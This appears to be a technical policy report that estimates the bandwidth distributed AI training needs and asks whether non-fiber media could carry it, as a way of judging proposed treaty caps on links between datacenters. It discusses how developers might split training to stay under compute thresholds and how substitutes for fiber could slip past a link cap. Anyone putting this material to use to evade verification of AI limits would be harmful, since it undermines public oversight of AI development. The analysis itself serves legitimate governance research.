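# Radio, laser, satellite and shipped storage as substitutes for fiber between AI training sites

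## Why AI training sites are linked by fiber, and what a cap on fiber would leave open

Distributed training means training one AI model on chips in several datacenters at once. Companies have adopted it because the largest training jobs need more electricity than a single location can easily supply. The datacenters have to exchange large amounts of data during training, and today they do so over optical fiber. Some researchers who study how governments could verify limits on AI have proposed capping the data rate between AI chips. Applied between datacenters, such a cap would first affect fiber. But data can also travel by microwave radio, by laser through the air, by satellite, or on storage drives carried by truck or aircraft, so how much a cap on fiber would achieve depends on how well these other routes could replace fiber.

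### How several sites train one model

A large language model consists mainly of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers in small steps. At each step, the chips run a batch of text through the model, compare its predictions with the real text, and compute a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would reduce the error. The chips then update the weights and start on the next batch.

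When one building cannot hold or power all the chips, developers usually use data parallelism, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes as training several copies of the model concurrently. Each copy learns from a different part of the data, and the copies then reconcile their weights. Each full copy has its own site, meaning one datacenter or one group of chips with fast internal links.

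At every step of ordinary training, each site computes a gradient from its own share of the batch. The sites then exchange and average their gradients, and all apply the same average so that their copies of the model stay identical. No site can finish the step until the average arrives. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of the company's cloud business, explains that one slow part holds up the entire job while the rest of the GPUs, the chips that do the calculating, sit idle.

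Engineers can also divide a training job by giving different layers of the model to different chips (pipeline parallelism) or by splitting single matrix multiplications among chips (tensor parallelism). *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta combines these methods in training runs on 100,000 GPUs spread over several buildings. Tensor parallelism needs so much bandwidth that Meta confines it to one zone of a building. Meta uses data parallelism between buildings, because the chips can send the gradient of one layer while they are still computing the gradients of others. In that arrangement, 11.3% of all network traffic crosses between buildings. Mixture-of-experts models contain many sub-networks (experts) and use only a few of them for any given word. Their gradient data grow with the number of experts, and Li and colleagues found that pipeline parallelism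 can then be better than data parallelism for the links between buildings.

Meta's production links are fairly short, but the company is planning for regions more than 200 km apart because power grids cannot power enough chips in one place. There is less published evidence of training over long distances. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, mentions a test in which Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model between two datacenters 1,000 km apart. Kryś and colleagues list GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 among the models trained in more than one datacenter, but the companies have not published the distances.

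### Low-communication training

In low-communication training, each site trains its own copy of the model and synchronizes it with the others only at intervals, rather than after every step. Later work mostly builds on DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), a method from Google DeepMind.

In the procedure of Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, all sites begin a round with the same weights. Each site then takes H ordinary training steps on its own data without contacting the others. These are the inner steps, and H is the synchronization interval. At the end of the round each site subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with. The difference is the site's outer gradient, which holds one number for every weight in the model, and it is what the sites send each other. They average their outer gradients, and a second optimizer applies the average to the weights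 with which the round began. That is the outer update, and every site takes its result as the starting point for the next round. For k sites, with θ for the shared starting weights and θᵢ for the weights at site i after H steps, the average is

Δ = (1/k) × [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θₖ)]

An older method, federated averaging, moves the shared weights straight to this average. DiLoCo instead uses an outer optimizer with momentum, so each outer update carries forward some of the movement from earlier rounds. Douillard and colleagues tried several outer optimizers and got the best results from this one. With H set to 1 and plain gradient descent as the optimizer, the procedure is the same as ordinary data parallelism. A larger H lets the sites train longer between exchanges.

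Raising H reduces communication because workers send outer gradients less often. Each outer gradient still holds as many numbers as an ordinary gradient. In their main experiment, Douillard and colleagues used eight workers and H = 500, which cut communication by a factor of 500. The resulting model predicted text slightly better than one trained in the ordinary way on the same amount of data and compute.

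Training this way is less efficient because the copies drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them only approximates the result of keeping them constantly in agreement. The 2023 experiments provide little evidence of how that inefficiency grows, since their largest model had 400 million parameters. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reviews later work and estimates that going from one participant to eight has about the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. By then, the largest such runs over the internet had used roughly 1,000 times less compute than the largest models of the day. Two or three big datacenters would have fewer copies to reconcile and much better links than thousands of volunteers, but these small runs are only indirect evidence for models at the frontier.

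### What fiber carries

In a fiber link, each transmitter sends data on one wavelength of light, and equipment at each end lets a single strand of glass carry many wavelengths. Two strands make a pair, one for each direction, and a cable contains many pairs. Epoch AI treats products that carry 800 Gbit/s per wavelength and 64 wavelengths per pair as standard, and bases its prices on a 288-strand cable.

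| Unit | Data rate in each direction | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One wavelength | 0.8 Tbit/s | Standard equipment, according to Epoch AI |
| One fiber pair | about 51 Tbit/s | 64 wavelengths |
| One 288-strand cable | about 7,400 Tbit/s | 144 pairs |

A pair can carry more than 51 Tbit/s if its owner installs better equipment. In October 2026 the trade publication Mediasat quoted Yan Chao, an engineer at a laboratory of China's state-owned CICT group, who put the ceiling for standard commercial fiber at around 100 Tbit/s in the C and L bands, two neighboring ranges of infrared wavelengths. Published research supports this as a practical limit. *Capacity increases obtained extending the transmission bandwidth in optical communication systems* (2019) cites a 2018 experiment that sent 94.9 Tbit/s over 1,900 km of single-mode fiber in those two bands. *Why compensating fibre nonlinearity will never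 meet capacity demands* (2015) gives a theoretical upper bound of 393 Tbit/s for the same bands, about four times the experimental result.

Engineers can also use more wavelength bands. *Record 202.3 Tb/s Transmission over Field-Deployed Fibre using 15.6 THz S+C+L-Bands* (2024) reports reaching that rate outside the laboratory by adding the S band to the C and L bands. It also notes that most installed links use only the C band, so a typical working strand carries well under 100 Tbit/s. The highest rate in the range, and the one that prompted Yan's remark, is 3.2 Pbit/s (3,200 Tbit/s) through 10.3 km of a special 24-core fiber. For comparison, the research firm TeleGeography estimates the world's total international bandwidth at 2,259 Tbit/s.

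Microsoft has described one working network between AI sites in some detail. It joins the company's Fairwater datacenter in Atlanta to an earlier one in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) away according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*, over fiber that carries only AI traffic. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) cites more than 120,000 new fiber miles in the United States within a year. Fiber miles usually count every strand in a cable, so the routes are probably much shorter. Some of the strands are new, and Microsoft repurposed others it had bought years earlier. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, put the company's contracts with fiber firms at more than $10 billion. Microsoft says it built the sites so far apart because of the availability of land and power. Its two accounts do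 not give the data rate between Atlanta and Wisconsin or name a model that the two sites have trained together.

### A ten-gigawatt design

Epoch AI estimated what it would take for sites to exchange data at every training step, at a scale nobody has yet built. Its hypothetical network places a datacenter next to each of 23 gas-fired power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 MW to spare, and connects the datacenters with 4,800 km of fiber. Together the sites would draw 10 GW, more than the country's largest power plant can generate, and would train a 72-trillion-parameter model in about 100 days.

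The required data rate depends on the length of a training step. To finish in 100 days, the sites would have to complete a step roughly every 4.8 seconds, and Epoch AI allowed synchronization to add at most 5% to that, or about a quarter of a second. The sites form a ring and pass partial sums of the gradient to their neighbors in both directions until every site holds the total. Each link carries about one full gradient per step, which is 72 trillion 16-bit numbers, or 1.15 petabits. Sending that at 6 Pbit/s takes about 190 milliseconds, and the travel time around the network adds another 24 milliseconds.

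A rate of 6 Pbit/s is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a modern transatlantic cable. On land it needs about 120 fiber pairs, which fit in one 288-strand cable. Epoch AI estimates that buying and laying the fiber would cost some $290 million and the switches $120 million, against about $90 billion to construct the datacenters, so the network adds less than 1%. The design is hypothetical, and the estimate leaves out the cost of getting permits across many states, a process Epoch AI expects to be complex. Epoch AI also thinks companies would rather build single large campuses for as long as they can find the power. Still, the network's low relative cost largely explains why AI companies use fiber. An operator already spending tens of billions on buildings and chips has little commercial reason to consider any other medium over land unless something prevents it from laying or leasing cable.

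### From limits on sites to limits on links

The same design shows why regulators who limit the size of sites soon have to consider the links between them. None of the 23 sites would draw more than about 800 MW, yet together they would have about as much computing power as all the AI chips deployed when Epoch AI did its calculation. A rule that applied to each site separately would not limit that total.

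*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would set thresholds for the total computation in a training run and verify compliance by tracking AI chips. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that verification depends on knowing how the chips are used as well as where they are. If a threshold applies to each run or site, a developer could try to stay under it by splitting the work into smaller pieces. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring. They argue that low-communication methods have made it much more feasible, though they are unsure how likely anyone is to attempt it.

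*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) traces the idea of limiting the links back to Kulp and colleagues, who in 2024 proposed a "Fixed Set", a small group of chips that have fast connections to each other but are hard to network with more chips. In November 2024, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI published a report that set out the theory behind a bandwidth limit and suggested tentative values for it.

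Sarbakysh and Moskvin start from the fact that copies of a model have to exchange gradients during training but don't need to communicate during inference, when the finished model answers users' questions. For DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, they estimate that ordinary training needs on the order of 100 gigabytes per second between groups of chips, and inference about one megabyte per second. A limit anywhere between these figures would block ordinary training and leave inference almost unaffected. They name progress in distributed training as the main threat to the assumption that training needs far more bandwidth than inference, although their small prototype detected a run that used DiLoCo, a distributed training method.

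*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, suggests a variant that would let exporters sell chips in fixed sets with restricted bandwidth. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers two others. One would replace the cables between server racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes per second, with connections of around 100 megabytes per second. The other would add devices that check whether traffic stays below 100 kilobytes per second.

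Most of these proposals draw the boundary around a rack or a small group of chips. A link cap, a legal or treaty limit on the data rate between AI datacenters, draws it around the whole site. The cap is less precise because it doesn't limit training inside one site and has to leave room for customer traffic, backups and other legitimate traffic.

The drafters of a link cap would also have to decide what counts as a link. Fiber is the obvious choice because companies use it and inspectors can find a cable, count its strands and meter it, but a rule that named only fiber would leave every other medium uncapped. A cap on the total data rate by any medium would cover them all, but enforcing it would depend on whether inspectors could find the traffic that did not go through a cable. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list a version of this weakness among the drawbacks of their own mechanism, since a limiter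 works only on the channels its designers know about and there may be others.

### Three questions about a substitute

Whether a medium can carry the data depends on how much the sites must send and how long they have to send it. With low-communication training, the amount is fixed and the time is fairly long. INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion parameters, was trained over the internet by participants who exchanged updates once every 38 minutes. A slow link may be good enough on such a schedule, provided it works most of the time and the updates do not arrive too late to be useful.

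Replacing fiber is far harder for ordinary training, where sites exchange data at every step. In Epoch AI's design, each exchange has to finish within a quarter of a second, about 1.8 million times in a row. A developer under a fiber cap could instead choose the slower schedule, in which exchanges are less frequent. People who say that radio or satellites could never replace fiber often have ordinary training in mind. They may well be right about it, but that does not settle whether the cap would constrain a developer who can use the slower schedule.

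Whether anyone would notice a substitute for fiber depends on other properties, such as how large its antennas are, whether its operator needs a license, and how much innocent traffic of the same kind there is. A substitute would do a treaty much harm only if it could deliver the updates in time and either inspectors couldn't readily spot it or the rules didn't cover it.

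## The data rate that weight synchronization needs

A link between two sites has to deliver each update before the next one is ready. The data rate this requires depends on how many weights the model has, how many bits the sites send per weight, how many sites there are, how many steps they run between exchanges and how long each step takes. For a model with a trillion parameters, the required rate ranges from more than a terabit per second down to a few gigabits per second, and perhaps to less than one gigabit per second. Most of that range comes from choices in the training software.

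### From weights to bits per second

In the simplest case, two sites swap outer gradients. If the model has N weights and each number takes b bits, each site sends N × b bits and receives the same amount. Each site can then compute the average itself.

With more sites, swapping everything with everyone would multiply the traffic, so training software usually passes partial sums around a ring, as in Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design. Suppose M sites take part. Each one divides its outer gradient into M equal pieces and sends one piece to the next site, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on. After M − 1 such transfers, every site holds the finished total for one piece. It takes another M − 1 transfers to hand the finished pieces around. Each site has then sent 2(M − 1) pieces, each of them 1/M of the whole. That amount is the payload, and dividing it by the time between exchanges gives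 the required rate:

payload = N × b × 2(M − 1)/M

required rate = payload / (H × t)

H is the number of steps between exchanges and t is the length of a step in seconds. The factor 2(M − 1)/M is 1 for two sites and 1.75 for eight, and it stays below 2 however many sites join.

The reference case for comparing the other media is two sites that train a model of one trillion parameters, with 10-second steps and an exchange every 100 steps, or 1,000 seconds. The table shows the data rate this case needs at different precisions and exchange intervals.

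| What the sites exchange | Time between exchanges | Payload, two sites | Required rate, two sites | Required rate, eight sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per weight, every step | 10 s | 2 TB | 1,600 Gbit/s | 2,800 Gbit/s |
| 16 bits per weight, every 100 steps | 1,000 s | 2 TB | 16 Gbit/s | 28 Gbit/s |
| 4 bits per weight, every 100 steps | 1,000 s | 0.5 TB | 4 Gbit/s | 7 Gbit/s |
| 4 bits per weight, every 24 steps | 240 s | 0.5 TB | about 17 Gbit/s | about 29 Gbit/s |

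Ordinary training at 1.6 Tbit/s, the highest of these rates, would fill only two of the 64 wavelengths on a standard fiber pair, and 4 Gbit/s would fill 1/200 of one wavelength. The difference between 1,600 and 4 Gbit/s matters much more for radio or satellite links.

The eight-site column assumes that the software rounds sums back to 4 bits at every hop. Two sites can exchange 4-bit numbers and add them in full precision after they arrive, but sites in a ring send sums, which need more than 4 bits without that rounding. If the sites avoid rounding by forwarding every original update to everyone, each of the eight has to send seven full updates per round, which requires 28 Gbit/s instead of 7.

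The formula also leaves out packet headers, error correction and repeated transmissions. A link that works only 90% of the time has to run at least 11% faster than the required rate while it is up.

### Average rate and link speed

The required rate is an average, so a link of that speed is enough only if it carries data all the time, which means the chips must keep training while an update is in transit. If the sites stop and wait for each update instead, a link at the required rate takes 1,000 seconds to deliver an update that took 1,000 seconds to compute, and the chips are idle half the time. To reach a compute utilization of U (the share of time that chips spend calculating), a stop-and-wait link needs U/(1 − U) times the required rate. For 95% utilization, that is 19 times the required rate, or 76 Gbit/s in the 4-bit reference case.

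In the original DiLoCo, sites stop training while they synchronize. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) makes three changes. Sites divide the model into fragments of three layers each and synchronize one fragment at a time, which replaces one large burst of data per interval with many small ones but does not reduce the total. They continue training while a fragment is in transit, so they apply it a little late. They also send each number of the outer gradient in 4 bits.

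To estimate the effect, Douillard and colleagues simulated the forward and backward passes through every layer and calculated how long the chips wait for the link. With exchanges every 100 steps, their method reached 95% utilization at 1 to 5 Gbit/s for models of 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters. Ordinary data parallelism needed 100 to 300 Gbit/s, though the appendix gives somewhat higher figures. The appendix also gives exact figures for the version with all three changes, which can be compared with the simple formula for two sites.

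| Model size | Step time | Required rate by the formula (4 bits, H = 100) | Simulated rate for 95% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.1 s | 0.4 Gbit/s | 2.0 Gbit/s |
| 10 billion | 0.8 s | 0.5 Gbit/s | 1.4 Gbit/s |
| 100 billion | 4.9 s | 0.8 Gbit/s | 1.1 Gbit/s |

The gap narrows as the model grows, probably because larger models are split into more fragments. The smallest model has 8 fragments and sends one every 11 steps. Each must arrive within about one step, so the link is idle the rest of the time. The largest model has 36 fragments and sends one every second step, which is much closer to a steady stream. For a trillion-parameter model with many layers, the formula should therefore give a rate that is only slightly too low.

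These rates come from a simulator that covers only the links between datacenters and ignores the network inside them. Its step times are also estimates. The main text assumes that chips achieve 40% of their theoretical speed and the appendix assumes 60%, which would change the step time and the required rate by a factor of 1.5. The actual training runs were much smaller. In one of them, a 1-billion-parameter model processed 250 billion tokens (word fragments) with two copies, which exchanged 11 terabytes in total. Ordinary training would have exchanged 4,418 terabytes to reach the same final loss (a measure of prediction error). This 400-fold reduction matches the formula, which gives a factor of 100 from the interval and 4 from the smaller numbers.

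In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) studied training over connections like those people have at home. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on eight single-GPU workers that exchanged uncompressed updates every 100 steps. In their simulator, a 200 Mbit/s link kept the GPUs busy 53% of the time with DiLoCo and 1% of the time with ordinary training. Their variant, which averages the weights in the background during the next round, kept them busy all the time, but its perplexity, another measure of prediction error, was slightly higher, at 15.91 against 15.52 for DiLoCo.

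The result is a useful check on the formula because the paper also estimates that the variant would take 16 weeks to process a trillion tokens. At the paper's batch size, each step would take about five seconds. If each number takes 32 bits, which the paper does not state but which fits its figures, the formula gives a required rate of about 166 Mbit/s. In the simulator, a 200 Mbit/s link reaches full utilization at an interval of about 90 steps, equivalent to 180 Mbit/s at 100 steps. So when an exchange can run in the background for a whole interval, the link speed needed is very close to the average rate.

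### Decoupled DiLoCo

Google's most detailed bandwidth figures come from *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026). The sites no longer train in lockstep. Each one sends fragments of its model to a central synchronizer, which combines whatever has arrived and sends the result back, so the others can continue if one site fails. The model has 24 fragments, and the sites exchange one per step, so each fragment is exchanged once every 24 steps. The software makes the fragments about equal in size, which keeps the traffic nearly constant.

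The authors simulated the bandwidth needed for a 5-billion-parameter model. With eight datacenters and one-second steps, they give these rates for 95% utilization:

| Method | Simulated rate | Required rate by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, 16 bits | 198 Gbit/s | 140 Gbit/s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 bits | 3.3 Gbit/s | 5.8 Gbit/s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 4 bits | 0.84 Gbit/s | 1.5 Gbit/s |

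The simulated figure for data parallelism is higher than the formula's, probably because a site can send gradients only once the backward pass has started to produce them. The backward pass takes up roughly the last two thirds of a step. At 95% utilization the site can also wait another 0.05 seconds, so it has about 0.72 seconds to send 140 gigabits, which requires about 195 Gbit/s. The same calculation reproduces the simulated rates for 50%, 75% and 90% utilization, but not the one for 99%.

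The figures for Decoupled DiLoCo are harder to accept because they are lower than the average data rate. A 3.3 Gbit/s link cannot carry an average of 5.8 Gbit/s, however the software schedules the transfers. The paper does not explain the difference. The system always has two fragments in transit, and the simulator may have given each one the full speed of the link when they would have to share it. Doubling the two figures gives 6.6 and 1.7 Gbit/s, slightly above the formula's results, as one would expect. This explanation is a guess, but the formula is safer to use for planning. According to the formula, the 16-bit version needs 1/24 of the bandwidth of ordinary training, compared with 1/60 according to the simulated figures.

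The paper also reports a test over a real network, in which a 12-billion-parameter model was trained with eight learners (the paper's word for sites) across the United States: one in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two in the Great Plains. Training ran at about the same speed as with all eight in one datacenter. Ordinary data parallelism over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The paper calls this comparison somewhat contrived, because a company planning a large data-parallel run would reserve extra bandwidth, and none was reserved for the test.

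The paper doesn't give the speed of the links. By the formula, each site had to send about 14 gigabits per step, which would have required 2.8 Gbit/s if a step took five seconds. The run is good evidence that sites thousands of kilometers apart can complete the exchange while they compute, using an ordinary datacenter network. It doesn't show that any particular link speed is enough, and Google's network is presumably fast.

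The required rate does not include the data a site needs when it joins late or restarts after failing completely. *Decoupled DiLoCo* has such a site first copy the weights and the optimizer's two running averages, a total of three numbers for every weight. The system allows one full cycle for this. In the reference case, at 16 bits per number, the copy would be 6 TB. A 4 Gbit/s link would take more than three hours to transfer it even if it carried nothing else, and finishing within 1,000 seconds would take 48 Gbit/s. A developer with a slow link could keep recent copies at each site, or accept that a restarted site misses several rounds.

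### How few bits per weight

Published results differ more on compression than on any other part of the formula. An outer gradient tolerates rough rounding because it is a sum of many small steps and because the sites average several outer gradients. Douillard and colleagues used a 4-bit format, with one bit for the sign and three for the order of magnitude, and saw no loss of quality. Sending only some of the numbers and setting the others to zero worked significantly worse in their tests, especially when they chose the numbers at random.

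*Decoupled DiLoCo* tested how far outer gradients can be rounded. Each run trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 26 billion tokens with frequent simulated hardware failures, and the runs differed only in the number of bits used for the outer gradients.

| Bits per value | Change in loss | Average text score | Average vision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | baseline | 55.4 | 36.6 |
| 4 | +0.09% | 55.3 | 34.4 |
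| 2 | +32% | 42.6 | 5.3 |
| 1 | +83% | 37.3 | 0.0 |

Rounding to four bits barely affected the loss or the text results. The vision average fell by about two points, but more than half of that drop came from a single benchmark whose scores also fluctuated in the paper's other tables. The model was much worse at two bits. More advanced schemes might do better, according to the paper, so the result shows a limit of this kind of rounding, not of compression in general.

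Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, seems to have gone well past that limit. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained it over the internet with participants who did not have to trust each other, and they report compressing the updates about 146-fold. That leaves 0.22 bits per weight if the uncompressed updates used 32-bit numbers, or 0.11 if they used 16-bit numbers. The reported ratio matches a 32-bit baseline if each participant sends the 64 largest of every 4,096 values, with 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position, which reduces 131,072 bits to 896.

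In the reference case, 0.22 bits per weight would mean a payload of about 27 GB and a required rate of about 0.22 Gbit/s, about 18 times less than with 4-bit numbers. The saving shrinks as more sites join, because each site selects different weights and the sum of their updates is less sparse. The sites may therefore have to forward every update separately, which with eight sites would require about 1.5 Gbit/s per site.

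Methods that send under 2% of the values usually keep what they did not send and add it to the next update, so a small but persistent change eventually gets through. That makes the Covenant-72B result plausible, even though Douillard and colleagues found that dropping values did harm. It does not show how much the compression degrades a model of a given size. Measuring that would require training a second 72-billion-parameter model on the same data without compression, which is expensive.

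How well a link cap would work depends largely on whether such compression works in practice. If the proposed limit of 100 megabytes per second (0.8 Gbit/s) between server racks were applied to a whole site, it would allow a fifth of the data rate that the 4-bit reference case needs, but nearly four times the rate needed with 146-fold compression.

### Experts and the length of a step

Most of the largest models are mixtures of experts, which use only a few experts for each token, but this does not reduce the bandwidth needed in the same proportion. Each training step processes millions of tokens, which together use practically every expert, so nearly all the weights have changed after 100 steps. The sites then have to reconcile all of them.

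Douillard and colleagues simulated this for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and, by their count, uses 35 billion of them per token. When the sites exchanged all the parameters and each step took 20.1 seconds, their method came close to full utilization at 4 Gbit/s, while data parallelism needed 1 Tbit/s. The formula gives 1.3 Gbit/s at 4 bits per parameter and H = 100, and would give 0.07 Gbit/s if the sites could exchange only the active parameters. Of the published simulations, this one is closest to the reference case in model size.

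Mixtures of experts are demanding for a further reason, which becomes clear from what determines the length of a step. A standard rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. A site that processes B tokens per step and performs F operations per second therefore needs t = 6 × Nₐ × B / F seconds, where Nₐ is the number of active parameters. Putting this into the formula for two sites gives

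required rate = (N/Nₐ) × b × F / (6 × B × H)

In a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, N/Nₐ is 1, so the required data rate does not depend on the model's size. A larger model has more data to send, but its steps take proportionally longer, which is why the simulated rates for 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters are so similar. In DeepSeek-V3 the ratio is about 19, so a site needs about 19 times the bandwidth it would need for a dense model at the same batch size.

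The reference case may understate the required rate because it assumes 10-second steps, and a developer with more chips will finish a step sooner unless the batch grows as well. By the same expression, if DeepSeek-V3 ran on ten times as many chips with the same batch, its steps would take two seconds and it would need 13 Gbit/s instead of 1.3. Developers do use larger batches on larger clusters, but beyond a certain batch size the model learns less per token. A trillion-parameter mixture of experts on two very large sites could therefore need several times the rates in the table, unless its developer lengthened the synchronization interval.

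### From billions of parameters to a trillion

A trillion 4-bit numbers take up half a terabyte, so the amount of data can be calculated directly. The claim that a trillion-parameter model still trains well when its sites exchange 4-bit updates every 100 steps is extrapolated from smaller models. Except for Covenant-72B, those models are at least a hundred times smaller.

Some of the results are close to those of ordinary training. In *Streaming DiLoCo*, with two copies and H = 100, the loss was 3.56 against 3.51 for ordinary training at 35 million parameters, and 2.26 against 2.25 at 4 billion. In the largest comparison in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a 9-billion-parameter model trained with eight learners and H = 24 averaged 68.0 on text benchmarks, against 67.8 for ordinary training, and 55.3 on vision benchmarks, against 56.2. *Decoupled DiLoCo* also reports comparable results for mixtures of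 experts with up to 3.8 billion active parameters. It notes that this may be surprising, because each learner can balance the load among experts only within its own copy. The paper concludes that the method compares better with ordinary training as models grow.

Koneputugodage and colleagues got less favorable results. With eight workers and H = 100, DiLoCo ended at a perplexity of 15.52, compared with 14.85 for ordinary training. Longer intervals hardly affected a model of 160 million parameters but were noticeably worse at 600 million and 1.5 billion. The researchers take this to mean that larger models tolerate long intervals less well. The studies used different data, numbers of sites and intervals, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But the favorable results come from two copies at H = 100 or eight learners at H = 24, and neither quite matches the combination of many copies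 and long intervals that a developer with many sites and slow links would want.

The 12-billion-parameter run adds little on this point, because the reported results cover its speed but not the model's quality. Covenant-72B, which is within a factor of 14 of a trillion parameters, makes it unlikely that low-communication training fails outright somewhere above 10 billion, although the model may still have taken much more computation than necessary.

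If quality suffered at a trillion parameters, a developer could exchange updates every 24 steps, as Google did, which would raise the 4-bit reference rate to 17 Gbit/s. Going back to 16 bits as well would raise it to 67 Gbit/s. For two sites, 4 to 17 Gbit/s seems a reasonable planning range. The 0.2 Gbit/s that Covenant-72B suggests is possible, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

### Sending weights out for reinforcement learning

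All these results concern pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers usually follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from a score for each attempt. Much of the computation goes into producing the attempts, which can be done at other sites. Those sites only run the model, so they send no gradients.

Most of the traffic between such sites consists of new weights, which the training site sends out regularly. The other sites return text and scores, and a site producing a million tokens per second, at four bytes each, would send back only 32 Mbit/s. A trillion weights at 16 bits each come to 2 TB, so sending a new version every 1,000 seconds requires 16 Gbit/s to each receiving site. Because every site receives the same file, the sites can pass it on to each other or receive a single broadcast. In pre-training, each site has a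 different update to contribute, and a broadcast could deliver only the finished average.

The 4-bit results for outer gradients do not carry over directly, because sites in pre-training apply those corrections to weights they hold in full precision, while a generating site runs on whatever weights it receives. The training site could send 8-bit weights and halve the traffic, if the model still performs well enough at that precision. It could also send only the weights that differ from the previous version. Single updates in reinforcement learning tend to be small, and changes that disappear when the weights are rounded to 16 bits need not be sent. If training also spans several sites, those sites still have to synchronize with each other, and the formula for pre-training applies to the links between them.

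## How late an update may arrive

A link can have a high enough average data rate and still deliver each update too late to be useful. The total delay is propagation delay plus transfer time. Propagation delay is the time a signal takes to cover the distance, whatever the amount of data. Transfer time is the payload divided by the link's data rate. The sites can stop training while they wait, which leaves their chips idle, or carry on, in which case each update is out of date when it arrives. An update's staleness is the number of inner steps a site has taken since the weights on which the update was based.

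### Propagation delay

Light and radio waves travel about 300,000 km per second in air. Light in glass fiber is about a third slower, at roughly 204,000 km per second. The one-way delay is the path length divided by the speed.

Most of a satellite signal's path is usually the trip up and down. The table's figures are for low-orbit satellites at 550 km and geostationary satellites at 35,786 km, assuming the satellite is midway between the sites. A single low-orbit satellite cannot reach two sites 10,000 km apart at once, so the signal travels 550 km up, about 10,860 km along a chain of satellites, and 550 km down.

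| Medium | Sites 100 km apart | Sites 1,000 km apart | Sites 10,000 km apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiber | 0.5 ms | 4.9 ms | 49 ms |
| Radio or laser in air | 0.3 ms | 3.3 ms | 33 ms |
| Low-orbit satellites | 3.7 ms (1,105 km path) | 5.1 ms (1,515 km path) | 40 ms (11,960 km path) |
| Geostationary satellite | 239 ms (71,570 km path) | 239 ms (71,620 km path) | 253 ms (75,840 km path) |

These are minimum values. Fiber rarely follows a straight line, radio and laser links over land need relay stations, and all equipment adds delay. A geostationary satellite low on the horizon adds up to about 40 ms. Even so, only the geostationary route is much slower than fiber over long distances, and low-orbit satellites are slightly faster than fiber over 10,000 km.

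In the reference case, a site sends 0.5 TB, or 4,000 gigabits, in each exchange. At 4 Gbit/s the transfer takes 1,000 seconds, and a geostationary satellite would add a quarter of a second, or 0.025%. With more sites the delay occurs several times, because the partial sums go around a ring of M sites in 2(M − 1) consecutive transfers. Eight sites need 14 transfers, so a geostationary satellite would add about 3.3 seconds, still a small fraction of 1,000 seconds.

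Training that synchronizes at every step is much more sensitive to delay. Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design allows a quarter of a second for each exchange, and a single hop through a geostationary satellite would take up nearly all of that time before any data arrived.

### When the sites wait

If the sites stop training during each exchange, their compute utilization is

utilization = H × t / (H × t + transfer time + delay)

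where H × t is the time they spend on computation between exchanges. In the reference case, a tenfold increase in link speed, from 4 to 40 Gbit/s, raises utilization from 50% to 91%. Replacing 1,000 km of fiber with a geostationary hop at the same data rate would lower that figure by about 0.02 percentage points.

Suppose eight sites exchange 16-bit gradients at every 10-second step over 32 Tbit/s links. They would reach 91% utilization over 1,000 km of fiber, but only 70% if each transfer had the delay of a geostationary satellite. No geostationary link has that much bandwidth, but assuming the same bandwidth in both cases isolates the effect of the delay.

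*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) simulates sites that wait in this way. In the simulation for DeepSeek-V3, with 20-second steps and H = 100, 50% utilization requires 4.3 Gbit/s and 95% requires 72 Gbit/s. With 16-bit numbers, the formula gives somewhat higher rates of 5.4 and 102 Gbit/s. Raising H to 300 lowers the simulated rate for 95% utilization to 28 Gbit/s.

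### How delay can slow the transfer itself

A long propagation delay can also reduce the data rate under TCP, the protocol most networks use to control transmission. In TCP, the receiver acknowledges the data it gets, and the sender limits how much data it leaves unacknowledged. To keep a link full, that limit must be at least the bandwidth-delay product, which is the data rate multiplied by the round-trip time. At 4 Gbit/s, this is about 5 MB over 1,000 km of fiber and 240 MB by geostationary satellite. If the limit is smaller, the sender has to wait for acknowledgments, however fast the link is.

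Palak, Reddy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving training time and GPU utilization in geo-distributed language model training*, measured this effect while developing Atlas, a Microsoft Research system for training across several datacenters. PyTorch, the software they used for training, opened only one TCP connection between each pair of machines. The data rate of one connection fell steeply as they increased the latency:

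| Latency | Rate of one connection | Rate × latency |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 1,220 Mbit/s | 12.2 Mbit |
| 20 ms | 600 Mbit/s | 12.0 Mbit |
| 30 ms | 396 Mbit/s | 11.9 Mbit |
| 40 ms | 293 Mbit/s | 11.7 Mbit |

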